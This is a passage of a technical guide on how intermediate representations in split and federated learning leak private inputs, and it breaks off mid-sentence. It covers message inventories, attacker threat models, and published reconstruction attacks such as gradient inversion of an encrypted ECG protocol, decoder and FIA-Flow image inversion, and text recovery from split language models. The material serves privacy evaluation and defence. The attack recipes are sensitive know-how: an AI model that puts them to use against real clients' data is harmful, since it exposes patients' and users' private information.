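# Which Intermediate Representations Leak Private Inputs in Split and Federated Learning, and How to Decide What Leaves the Device

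## What split and federated learning send, and what counts as a leak

Split learning and federated learning train a machine learning model on data that stays with its holder. The holder (the client) might be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It runs part of the training on its own hardware and sends another party (the server) something computed from the data. In split learning, the client sends the output of the first few layers of a neural network, while in federated learning it sends a change to the model's weights. Both are intermediate representations, meaning anything that the training process computes from the private input along the way. The privacy of either method depends on how much someone who reads these messages can work out about the input.

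Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016 with phones in mind. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wrote that the photos people take and everything they type, including passwords, are worth learning from but often too sensitive or too large to copy to a data centre. Split learning came from MIT, where Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, were thinking of health care and finance. In those fields, labelled examples are scarce, and the institutions that hold them may have to keep them private and often lack the computing power for a large network.

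### One training step of split learning

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on. Gupta and Raskar write the layers as $L_0, L_1, \dots, L_N$, so the output for an input $x$ is $L_N(\dots L_1(L_0(x)))$. For example, the input could be the pixel values of a chest X-ray, and the output could be a probability of pneumonia.

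Training compares that output with the right answer (the label) and computes a loss $\ell$, a single number that is large when the prediction is bad. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A chain can be cut anywhere. Write $f_c$ for the layers up to the cut, which the client runs, and $f_s$ for the rest, which the server runs. In roughly the notation of Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, one step on an image $x$ with label $y$ goes like this:

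1. The client computes $z = f_c(x)$ and sends $z$ to the server, together with $y$.
2. The server computes the prediction $\hat{y} = f_s(z)$ and the loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$.
3. The server backpropagates through its own layers, updates them, and sends back $\partial \ell / \partial z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers it received.
4. The client carries on from there. With $\theta_c$ for its weights, the chain rule gives $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_c} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_c}$, and the client updates $\theta_c$.

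The vector $z$ is the cut-layer activation, which many papers call "smashed data". After training, the client can keep sending $z$ for each new image, without a label, and get a prediction back. This is called split inference.

These four steps produce exactly the same weight changes as ordinary training on one machine. Gupta and Raskar extend the proof to many clients who take turns training, each starting with a copy of the previous client's client-side weights. The result holds if the initial weights and the order of the data match those used on one machine. Splitting the network therefore doesn't reduce accuracy. It also doesn't make $z$ less informative, because the client sends the same activation that the unsplit network would compute.

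### FedSGD and FedAvg

In federated learning the client runs the whole network, and no activation leaves. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in the system. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a random selection of clients. In the simpler algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, FedSGD, each selected client treats its local data as one batch, computes the average gradient $g_k$ at $w_t$, and sends it. If every client takes part, the server then applies

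$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A client could equally send its new weights $w_t - \eta g_k$. Anyone who knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ can turn one into the other, so from a privacy standpoint these are the same message.

In FedAvg, a client takes many training steps before it sends anything to the server. It splits its data into batches of size $B$, applies the update $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$ for each batch $b$, passes over its data $E$ times, and sends only the final weights. The server averages the clients' weights, weighting each client by its number of examples $n_k$. A client takes $E n_k / B$ local steps, so one with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps per round. FedSGD is the special case with one pass and one batch containing all the client's data. FedAvg was designed to reduce communication, and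 McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with FedSGD. It also changes what the server receives, which in this example is the net effect of 300 gradients, nearly all computed at intermediate weights that are never sent to the server.

Federated and split learning suit different clients. McMahan and colleagues judged that phones would be limited by upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and hardly at all by computation. A small hospital or a cheap sensor may instead be limited by computation. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods with 100 clients training an image classifier on a standard set of small photographs. Federated learning took 29.4 teraflops of computation per client and split learning 0.1548, about 190 times less. In a second test, split learning used more bandwidth than federated learning with 100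 clients (6 GB per client against 3 GB) but less with 500 (1.2 GB against 2.4 GB).

### Three variants

In step 1 above, the client sends the server the label, which in a hospital may be the diagnosis. The U-shaped split avoids this by keeping the last layers on the client as well as the first. The server runs only the middle layers and returns their output, and the client computes the loss locally. The client then sends back a gradient so that the server can update the middle layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that this doubles the traffic per step. They also explain that language models need this arrangement more than image classifiers do, because a language model learns to predict the next word. Its labels are the input text shifted by one place, so a client that sends the labels also reveals the text.

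In plain split learning, clients train one after another. Split federated learning removes this wait. In *SplitFed*, Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) have all clients run their first layers in parallel and send the activations to a main server. Each client also sends the update to its own layers to a second machine, the fed server, which averages these updates as in FedAvg and returns the result. In one version, the main server also averages its own layers across clients; in the other, it works through the clients' activations in random order. Each client therefore sends both activations and updates. Thapa and colleagues count the separation between the servers as a protection, since the main server receives activations without the layers that produced them. This protection fails if one organisation runs both servers and can read what each receives.

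In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different data about the same people train a model together. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Webank, a Chinese bank, building risk models with an invoice agency. The parties first match their records. Each then runs a local model on its own features and sends the output to the "active" party, which holds the labels. The active party computes the loss and returns a gradient to each of the others. If it also trains its own layers on top of these outputs, this is split learning with the features divided among the clients. The parties also have to exchange messages for every prediction after training.

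### "Raw data never leaves the device"

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) quotes Google's original description of federated learning as "keeping all the training data on device". That description is true of all these methods, but it only means that the client doesn't send the data in its original form. If the data is an X-ray, someone might still be able to rebuild it from what the client does send.

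McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, by the data processing inequality (computing something from data cannot add information about it), and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it gives little assurance of privacy, since a zip archive of the data satisfies it too. The second depends on the model, and a footnote in their paper gives a case where it fails. Suppose a model scores a message by adding up weights for the words in it, $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ counts how often word $j$ occurs. The gradient for weight $j$ is $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} x_j$, which is zero for every word the user did not type. For a single message with a non-zero loss gradient, the non-zero entries therefore show which words the user typed. The footnote adds that the sum of many gradients from a dense network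 is harder to attack, though attacks are still possible.

In *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) told organisations not to assume that the data exchanged is anonymous, and to assess each system separately. It also thought that reconstructing training data from gradients and weights would be impossible in most cases. These positions are compatible, but neither is enough to decide what to do about a particular system.

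Google has since dropped the promise that training data stays on the phone for its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes phones that upload the training data itself, encrypted, to trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of server processors whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read. Only programs on a published list can obtain the decryption keys. The older system uploaded gradients, and needed further cryptography and noise because the server could otherwise have read them. Judged by who can read what, the new system may well be an improvement if the hardware isolation works, even though the data leaves the phone.

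### How a layer can lose information and still keep the picture

An image may still be recoverable after a few layers of processing, even though many layers include steps that cannot be reversed in isolation. The common ReLU function, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling replaces a block of numbers with their average or maximum.

The units in a layer can together preserve an input even when each one loses information about it. For example, two units might compute $\max(0, x - 0.5)$ and $\max(0, 0.5 - x)$ for a pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1. The first gives zero for every dark pixel and the second gives zero for every bright one, but the two outputs together determine $x$ exactly. Early layers have plenty of room for this because many units process the same pixels. A first layer with 64 filters that halves the resolution turns a 224 by 224 greyscale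 image, which is 50,176 numbers, into 802,816 numbers, or sixteen for every pixel.

Averaging a block of four pixels replaces four numbers with one, which loses some information. If the image were random noise, the original values could not be recovered. But neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are mostly close in value, so the average is a decent guess at all four, and somebody who has studied thousands of other X-rays can guess much of the remaining detail. Gupta and Raskar acknowledged in their paper that neural networks can recover an entire image from part of it, and that this defeats simple obfuscation.

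Ordinary training also does little to remove private detail, because the loss function rewards good predictions but doesn't penalize keeping the patient's rib spacing in $z$. Still, the detail lost across layers adds up. The pneumonia classifier's final output is a single probability, which isn't enough to reconstruct the chest image. How quickly detail disappears between the first layer and the last has to be measured for each network.

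### What makes a message attackable

Gupta and Raskar's security argument was that the server would have to discover the client's weights before it could invert $z$, and that a fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent orderings. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, trying them all at one per second would take longer than the age of the universe. But this estimate applies only to an attacker who searches through weights. *NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has some of the raw training images and their activations, and trains a second network to map activations back to images. This attacker doesn't need the client's weights.

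So a claim that a message is safe means little until somebody says what the attacker already has. Call this prior knowledge $K$. It might include a copy of the client's layers, or auxiliary data, which is data resembling the private kind. Let $m$ be the message and $s$ the secret, and count a guess as a success if its error is at most some tolerance $\tau$. There are two probabilities to compare:

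- the baseline, which is the best chance of success for an attacker who has $K$ and never sees $m$;
- the best chance of success for an attacker who has $K$ and $m$.

A message is attackable, for a given attacker and secret, if seeing it raises the attacker's best chance of recovering the secret. It can't lower that chance, because the attacker can ignore it. Almost any message that depends on the input will raise the chance by some tiny amount, so a practical test also needs a threshold for how large an increase matters. The baseline, which is the attacker's chance without the message, follows *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), where it is the best reconstruction by an "oblivious" adversary without access to the output.

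Chest X-rays look rather alike, so an attacker who has never received a message from the hospital can produce an average one, with lungs, ribs and a heart in about the right places. A similar picture can pass for a successful reconstruction if nobody compares it with this baseline.

An attack that beats the baseline proves that the message is attackable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the message is safe, because a different attack, or the same attack with different knowledge, might succeed. There is also no agreed formal account of reconstruction. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, concluded that a single definition covering every case may not exist. They looked instead for conditions that guarantee protection and, separately, for conditions under which an attack has clearly succeeded.

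### Four things that can leak

The secret $s$ can be less than the whole image. Shabbir and colleagues sort the leaks in split learning into reconstruction of the input, inference of its properties and inference of its label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists membership inference as a separate privacy attack. Suppose a hospital trains on a chest X-ray that a radiologist has labelled "pneumonia", and the patient is a 58-year-old woman with a pacemaker.

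- If the whole input leaks, the attacker ends up with a picture of this woman's chest that is closer to the original than a typical X-ray would be.
- If an attribute leaks, the attacker learns that the patient is a woman, or that she has a pacemaker, perhaps without getting any usable picture. Neither fact has to matter for diagnosing pneumonia. If 3 patients in 100 have pacemakers, always answering "no pacemaker" is right 97% of the time, so 97% accuracy is no evidence of a leak.
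- If the label leaks, the attacker learns the diagnosis. In plain split training the client simply sends it. In a U-shaped split the label stays at home, and the test is whether the remaining messages give it away.
- If membership leaks, the attacker learns that this X-ray was in the training set. Here the attacker already has the image, and the secret is a yes or a no. That can still do harm: if the hospital trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, a yes discloses her condition.

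*SoK* (2025), a survey of data reconstruction, distinguishes membership inference, which decides whether a given sample was in the training set, from reconstruction, which is harder because it has no sample to start from. A perfect reconstruction of the entire training set would also reveal whether any given sample was in it. But a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that nothing leaked, since an image too blurred to identify a patient may still show the outline of a pacemaker.

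## List every message and state who might attack it

Comparing an attacker's chances with and without a message requires a list of the messages and a list of what the attacker already has. Neither list is difficult to make, but people get both wrong. In one published protocol, the client encrypted its activations but then sent the server two unencrypted gradients from which the server could calculate the activations.

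### The message inventory

A reliable way to list the messages is to go through the code for one training step and one prediction, and note every place where one machine sends something to another. The table lists these messages for the standard arrangements. Its rows for split training follow the eleven-step pipeline of Liu and colleagues. The last column gives places where copies could remain. These depend on the software, so they need to be checked in each system.

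| Arrangement | Message | Sender → receiver | How often | Where copies may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split training | Cut-layer activation | Client → server | Every batch | Server memory, logs |
| | Label | Client → server | Every batch | Server memory, logs |
| | Gradient at the cut | Server → client | Every batch | Both machines |
| | Trained client layers | Client → next client | Every turn | Next client's disk |
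| U-shaped training | Cut-layer activation | Client → server | Every batch | Server memory, logs |
| | Output of the middle layers | Server → client | Every batch | Both machines |
| | Gradient with respect to that output | Client → server | Every batch | Server memory, logs |
| | Gradient at the first cut | Server → client | Every batch | Both machines |
| Split federated training (in addition to the activations, labels and gradients of plain split training) | Trained client layers | Client → fed server | Every round | Fed server's checkpoints |
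| | Averaged client layers | Fed server → clients | Every round | Every client |
| Federated training | Gradient or new weights | Client → server | Every round | Server's checkpoints |
| | Normalisation statistics | Client → server | Usually with the weights | Server's checkpoints |
| | Number of training examples | Client → server | Every round | Server's records |
| | Averaged weights | Server → clients | Every round | Every client that took part |
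| Vertical federated training | Identifiers for matching records | Between the parties | Before training | Each party's matching table |
| | Output of the local model | Each party → active party | Every batch and every prediction | Active party's memory, logs |
| | Gradient with respect to that output | Active party → each party | Every batch | Both machines |
| Split inference | Cut-layer activation | Client → server | Every input, or every new word | Server memory, caches, logs |
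| | Prediction | Server → client | Every input, or every new word | Both machines |

The gradients at the cut are easy to overlook. In plain split learning, the server computes the gradient it returns to the client, so it learns nothing by sending it, but anyone else who can read the traffic might. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) tested an observer who reads the traffic of a split GPT-2, a small public language model, without access to the labels. The observer rebuilt 13.71% of short passages exactly from the activations alone, and 37.77% when it also had the returned gradients. In a U-shaped split, the client also sends the server a gradient computed from its private labels, which can give the server new information.

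Clients often send normalisation statistics without noticing, in the same file as the weights. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch and keep running averages of both for use after training. These statistics are computed from the client's private data. If a client trains on one X-ray at a time, each batch mean describes a single X-ray.

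Some copies never cross the network. A language model caches the vectors it computes from the earlier words in a conversation so that it doesn't have to process those words again for every new one. In split inference, the server builds its cache from the client's activations, and the cache may outlast the conversation. Logs, crash dumps and backups may keep messages for much longer.

Politis and Pappas's suite started with nine places where an attacker could read information. Three were on the network link, where an attacker could read the activations, the gradients, and the sizes and timing of packets. The others included leftover GPU memory and caches. After reviewing their threat model, they added five more, including stored logs and checkpoints. Much of their list is specific to language models (an X-ray classifier, for example, has no retrieved documents to leak), but it can still help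 find items missing from an inventory.

### An encrypted protocol with two unencrypted gradients

*Split Ways* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) uses a U-shaped split to classify heartbeats from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings into five types. The client runs two convolutional layers, which output 256 numbers per heartbeat. It sends these to the server under homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on numbers it can't read. The server's only layer, a linear one, turns the 256 numbers into five scores. The server returns the encrypted scores, and the client decrypts them, computes the loss and starts the backward pass.

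At that point the client sends two gradients in plaintext, one with respect to the five scores and one with respect to the server's weights. A later paper by the same researchers, *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023), shows that the server can combine them to get the activations.

For a batch of $n$ heartbeats, let $A$ be the $n \times 256$ matrix of activations and $W$ the server's $256 \times 5$ weight matrix. The scores are $Z = AW + b$, where $b$ holds a constant for each class. Write $G = \partial J/\partial Z$ for the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the scores, which is an $n \times 5$ matrix. The chain rule gives the first line below, and multiplying on the right by $G^{-1}$ gives the second:

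$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W} = A^{\top} G$$

$$A^{\top} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial W}\, G^{-1}$$

The server has both matrices on the right of the second line. Only a square matrix can have an inverse, so in the attack the server set the client's batch size to five, the number of classes. The activations it recovered closely resembled the client's. When the researchers plotted the recovered activations in chunks of 32 numbers, some chunks also closely resembled the raw ECG.

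There is a wrinkle in this argument, and it makes the leak worse. The client uses the softmax function to turn the five scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each row of $G$ therefore sums to zero, and a $5 \times 5$ matrix with that property has no exact inverse. (Rounding errors can make it look invertible to a computer, which may be why the attack still produced a recognisable result.) With four heartbeats or fewer the problem disappears. As long as the rows of $G$ are linearly independent, the server can use the pseudo-inverse:

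$$A^{\top} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial W}\, G^{\top}\left(G G^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Khan and colleagues trained with batches of four. Their server could have solved for the activations without asking the client to change anything.

The researchers admit, in one sentence about the backward pass, that sending both gradients leaks the activations. They sent both anyway because this let the server keep its weights in plaintext and limited the number of successive multiplications under encryption. But they still claim in the abstract that the raw data stays private, and they skipped the usual leakage measurements on the grounds that the activations were encrypted. An inventory with a row for each gradient would have made that harder to justify.

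The repair in *Split Without a Leak* needs an inventory too. In the new protocol the client no longer sends $\partial J/\partial W$, and the server computes it under encryption. This leaves the server's updated weights encrypted, so the server adds some fixed noise to them, sends them to the client for decryption, gets them back in plaintext and subtracts the noise. The server now knows its weights before and after the step, and it knows the step size $\eta$. It can work out

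$$\frac{W_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{new}}}{\eta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial W}$$

and it still receives $G$. As the protocol is written, then, the server seems able to recover the activations just as before. The encryption scheme is approximate, and dividing by a step size of 0.001 would magnify its small errors, so the attack might work less well in practice. But the protocol doesn't remove the information that the attack relies on.

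### Describing the attacker

The second step is to write down the attacker's position, behaviour and knowledge, how many messages it sees, and what it wants to find out.

An attacker's position determines which rows of the inventory they can read. The server can read everything clients send it. If the system uses ordinary transport encryption, an eavesdropper should see only ciphertext, although the sizes and timing of packets may still be visible. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (Usynin, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) describes this encryption as a protection against interception. In split federated learning, the entry should also record whether the attacker can read the messages at one server or both.

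Other clients are also well placed to attack, because they run the same first layers. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a client who trains an attack on its own data and then intercepts another client's activations. It also describes a server that colludes with a client, or poses as one to get the client's layers.

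The risk from each attacker depends partly on who holds any secret keys. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examines a defence in which the client scrambles its activations with a secret matrix and the server, which has the same key, unscrambles them on arrival. Tests on the network traffic found little leakage, but they don't cover an attacker who has broken into the server and can read the restored activations from its memory.

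An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and studies what it receives. A malicious server also tampers with the training, for instance by returning false gradients that push the client's layers to preserve more of the input. Tampering gives the attacker some control over the messages, but the client may notice. The boundary between the two isn't always clear. Nguyen and colleagues assumed a server that follows the protocol, but let it choose the batch size to suit its attack. If the server normally sets the batch size, a client would have no reason to be suspicious.

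An attacker may know the weights of the client's layers, only their architecture, or neither. If it knows the weights, it can run a guess $x'$ through the layers, compare $f_c(x')$ with the activation $z$ it received, and adjust $x'$ to bring them closer. If it knows only the architecture, it has to guess the weights too. *UnSplit*, an attack that *LightSplit* (2026) describes, does this by alternately adjusting its guesses of the weights and the input, and needs no other data. Another attack, *PCAT*, doesn't require the architecture either. It trains a stand-in for the client using successive versions of the server's own layers.

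Being able to query the client's layers is useful even to an attacker who can't inspect the weights. The attacker can feed in chosen inputs, record the activations, and train a second network to reconstruct the inputs from the activations. Anyone who can install an app that contains the first layers may be able to do this. Titcombe and colleagues point out that attackers with their own copy can take as long as they like, without querying a live system where someone might notice.

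Auxiliary data gives the attacker inputs to use in queries. It also shows what a plausible input looks like, so the attacker can fill in details that the activation has lost. The data doesn't have to match the private inputs closely. Titcombe and colleagues trained an attack on 5,000 images of handwritten letters and used it on handwritten digits. The results were blurrier than when the attack was trained on digits, but each digit was still recognizable.

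The number of messages matters because an attacker can combine them. Suppose the client runs the same input through unchanged layers $k$ times and sends the activation each time with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of the $k$ messages has noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so averaging a hundred messages reduces the noise tenfold. During training, the layers change between messages, so the attacker can't simply average them, but it still receives a new activation for each record on every pass over the data.

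If a server stores every activation, an attack developed next year may expose a client who took part in one round today. Titcombe and colleagues add that the attack may fail on early rounds, because the client's layers were different then.

Finally, the attacker's goal may be to recover the whole input, an attribute, a label or membership. A defence can work well against one goal and badly against another. In one test in the *LLM-Attack Suite*, the client mixed each activation with an older one. Politis and Pappas found that their attacks then rebuilt at most 1.48% of passages exactly but still recovered between 48% and 66% of the names, which might be the part that matters in a hospital's letters.

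### How published schemes describe attackers

Three recent surveys sort these choices differently. Shabbir and colleagues classify attacks on split learning by strategy, constraints (what the attacker needs) and effectiveness. Liu and colleagues, who cover the fine-tuning of language models, list in a table what each of twelve attacks on cut-layer activations requires. Cartmell and Williams (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems*, propose a single threat model for small connected devices such as sensors.

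| | Shabbir and colleagues | Liu and colleagues (table of attacks) | Cartmell and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Server or client | Server | Server, client or eavesdropper |
| Behaviour | Semi-honest or malicious, for both | Passive or active | Curious server, malicious client |
| Knowledge | Similar data, learning task, client architecture, labels | Client architecture, client weights, auxiliary data | No levels |
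| Messages seen | No category | Phase only: training, after convergence or inference | No category |
| Goal | Inputs, labels, properties, or manipulating the model | Inputs | Inputs (from models, gradients or traffic) and membership |

All three include a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct inputs, so any evaluation should cover at least that attacker. Only Cartmell and Williams have a separate category for eavesdroppers, but they leave out the malicious server, which is a serious gap if the server's operator is the party clients distrust. They also don't distinguish an attacker who knows the client's weights from one who doesn't, although that knowledge can determine whether an attack works.

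The two surveys of split learning cover the attacker's knowledge better, but neither fully records what the attacker knows about the client's weights. Shabbir and colleagues have no separate heading for the weights. Liu and colleagues have a column for them, but it allows only "known" or "unknown", and someone attacking a fine-tuned language model often knows the weights from before the fine-tuning. Their survey also marks attacks designed for or tested on language models, and none of the twelve attacks in the table has that mark. The table is therefore more a guide to what attacks on image models need than to what someone attacking a language model would have.

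None of the three has a category for how many messages the attacker sees. The record in Politis and Pappas's suite is closer to complete. It has separate entries for the target system, the attacker's position, observations, knowledge and computing budget, the text under attack, the measure of success, and the controls. Separating observations from knowledge lets a tester change one while holding the other fixed, as Politis and Pappas did when they added the returned gradients.

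### Public weights as the default for language models

An organisation that fine-tunes a language model usually starts from a pretrained one. If the pretrained weights are public, anyone can download the layers that the client started with. If they aren't, the server may belong to the company that made the model and so have them anyway. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) therefore assumes that the server knows the architecture and the pretrained weights, but not the exact weights at each step of fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) had already presented an attack for this situation. In split inference there may be no fine-tuning to hide, and *What Does the Server See?* (2026) assumes that the server has all of the model's weights.

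*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) also reports the GPT-2 experiment, which compares attacks using the public weights with attacks using the client's fine-tuned ones. An attacker who saw only activations after the sixth layer recovered 94.20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the public weights and 94.81% with the fine-tuned ones. The gap was wider for complete passages, at 13.71% against 20.23%. The client had fine-tuned on only 128 short passages, so its layers may not have changed much, and longer training could protect it more.

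*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes the opposite, that the server lacks the client's first two layers and its embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token). This rules out attacks that run guesses through those layers, but a small network trained on about 880 text samples still recovered about 59% of tokens. The layers are also hard to keep secret if they come from a public model, because only the changes from fine-tuning are secret.

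So for a language model built from a public one, a test should always give the attacker the public weights. If the trained layers leave the client, as they do in split federated learning, the attacker should get those too. Assuming the attacker knows less makes more sense for a network that a hospital has trained from scratch and never released.

### A filled-in template

The system below comes from *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026). The client hides its real data among decoys, and a "frame" is one set of real and decoy rows. The entries on storage and public weights are default assumptions, and the others describe the main experiment.

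| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | U-shaped training with Qwen3-0.6B, a public language model; the server stands in for eleven middle layers |
| Private input | Training text |
| Stays on the client | Text, labels, embeddings, first and last layers, private compression layer, keys |
| Message 1 | Client → server, every step: 80 rows of 64 numbers (32 real, 48 decoys), compressed, scrambled with a new key for each request, clipped and noised |
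| Message 2 | Server → client, every step: the server's output, clipped and noised |
| Message 3 | Client → server, every step: gradient of the loss with respect to that output, with no clipping or noise |
| Side information | Frame sizes, timing, session records |
| Storage | Assume that the server keeps everything |
| Attacker's position | The server, which reads messages after transport decryption |
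| Behaviour | Follows the protocol; tampering not tested |
| Knowledge | Public Qwen3 weights; the true text behind 2,048 frames; no keys |
| Messages seen | 4,096 frames per run; combining them across training steps not tested |
| Goal 1 and baseline | Tell real rows from decoys; calling every row a decoy is right 60% of the time |
| Goal 2 and baseline | Name the token behind a row; always naming the commonest token is right 5–6% of the time |
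| Threshold for goal 2 | Fail if the upper confidence limit for the best attack is more than one percentage point above the baseline |
| Also not tested | Timing, state stored on the server, membership, the server's replies |

The system passed its original evaluation, which covered only message 1. Nobody had listed message 3 as a privacy risk. The loss ignores the decoys, so the gradient for every decoy row is exactly zero, and the server can identify the 32 real rows by their nonzero gradients. Politis and Pappas ran the experiment nine times, and this method worked on all 4,096 frames each time. The decoys therefore fail to hide the real rows, but identifying those rows doesn't reveal the text by itself. When Politis and Pappas attacked the tokens, they beat the baseline by only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points.

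## Test the activations of image, sensor and tabular models

Split learning can't work without sending the cut-layer activation, so a test of an image, sensor or tabular model should start there. The tester takes the attacker's place, receives $z = f_c(x)$ and tries to rebuild $x$. The first attacks should assume the most knowledge that any attacker in the threat model could have because, in theory, if the best possible attack fails with the client's weights, every attack without them will fail too. In practice, some published attacks that use the weights do worse than others that don't, so a tester needs to run several.

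The first, quicker check is to plot the activations, which takes a few minutes. Each filter in a convolutional layer outputs a map with roughly the same layout as its input. In the encrypted ECG protocol described earlier, some of the plotted activations already looked like the raw recording.

### Attackers who know the client's weights

An attacker with a copy of the client's layers can run the search described earlier, adjusting a guess $x'$ until its activation matches $z$. The objective is

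$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert f_c(x') - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x')$$

Here $R$ penalizes implausible guesses, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. For images, $R$ is often the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures. The attacker starts with a neutral guess, such as a plain grey image, and updates it thousands of times by backpropagating to the pixels instead of the weights.

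The same search works on other kinds of data with a different $R$. For an ECG, $R$ could penalize sudden jumps between successive readings. For a short table record, the attacker may not need gradients. If a record holds only a patient's sex, an age in years and one of 50 diagnosis codes, there are about 10,000 possible records, and the attacker can run them all through $f_c$ on a laptop and keep the closest match.

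Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks of this kind in *What Your Features Reveal*, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The target was ResNet-50, an image classifier whose layers form four stages. The simplest attack adjusts the pixels directly. The second, called "deep image prior", adjusts the weights of an untrained network that generates the image, because such networks produce natural shapes more easily than noise. The third attack refines the second. The lower two rows of the table cover attackers who don't have ResNet-50's weights.

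| Attack | Attacker has | Cut after the first stage | Cut after the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel search | Weights | 13.8 dB, 0.60, 18% | 13.6 dB, 0.50, 3% |
| Deep image prior | Weights | 25.7 dB, 0.71, 40% | 13.6 dB, 0.45, 9% |
| Self-guided deep image prior | Weights | 27.9 dB, 0.75, 65% | 11.6 dB, 0.31, 5% |
| Trained decoder | 4,096 image–activation pairs | 29.9 dB, 0.81, 70% | 20.4 dB, 0.60, 6% |
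| FIA-Flow | 4,096 image–activation pairs | 30.0 dB, 0.81, 70% | 20.3 dB, 0.58, 18% |

The first number is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where each 10-decibel increase cuts the squared error to a tenth. The second is SSIM, and the third is the share of reconstructions in which a vision-language model recognized the same main object as in the original.

Two of the three attacks that use the weights recover a good copy of the photograph when the client runs only the first stage, but none does when it runs all four. The two attackers without the weights do better at both depths, at least in PSNR. Many different inputs can match a deep activation almost equally well, so a search that mainly optimizes for matching the activation may settle on one that looks nothing like a photograph. The attackers without the weights have learned from real photographs what the answer should look like.

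### Attackers who can query the client's layers

An attacker who can query the client's layers doesn't need their weights. The attacker pairs auxiliary images $x_i$ with their activations $z_i = f_c(x_i)$, trains a decoder $D$ on these pairs to minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert D(z_i) - x_i \rVert^2$$

and applies it to each private activation in a single pass. The same recipe works for heartbeats or table rows, although the error for a categorical column should count wrong categories instead of squared differences.

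Decoders trained with squared error produce blurry images. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best such decoder returns approximately the average of all the images that share an activation $z$. If half of the X-rays that share $z$ have a small nodule in one spot, the decoder draws the nodule at half strength.

FIA-Flow, which Ren and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, adds a second stage to sharpen the picture. Both stages work on the compressed codes of a public image autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a short code and back. The first stage is the trained decoder in the table, and it maps $z$ to a blurry code $a$. The second starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, and learns to move from $a$ towards the true image's code $b$. During training it sees points on the straight line between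 them,

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,b,$$

and learns to predict the direction $b - a$ from $a_t$ and $t$. At attack time it takes one step, $\hat{b} = a + v(a, 0)$, where $v$ is the predicted direction, and the autoencoder turns $\hat{b}$ into an image.

Ren and colleagues also tested cuts in between, after the third block of each of ResNet-50's four stages. From the first stage to the last, FIA-Flow's reconstructions reached 30.0, 29.7, 26.3 and 20.3 dB, and 70%, 70%, 63% and 18% of them showed the same main object as the original. Most of the protection therefore came from the last part of the network, where a client with a weak processor would least want to cut. Results were similar on other networks, including two transformers, a newer design than ResNet. FIA-Flow reached 27.3 dB and 63% for an early cut in Swin-B, and 20.1 dB and 30% for a cut after the final block of DINOv2-B.

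FIA-Flow doesn't need many pairs of images and activations. At ResNet-50's last stage, reducing them from 4,096 to 128 lowered the PSNR only from 20.3 to 19.0 dB and the same-object share from 18% to 12.5%. A query limit would have to be very strict to prevent the attack. But the attacker does need those 128 pairs, so somebody who only receives other people's activations can't use FIA-Flow as published.

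### Attackers who only receive activations

A server in ordinary split training has neither the client's weights nor a way to query them. If it knows their architecture, it can use UnSplit, which Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek published in 2022. The attack starts with random weights $\theta'$ and a grey image $x'$, and alternates between two searches:

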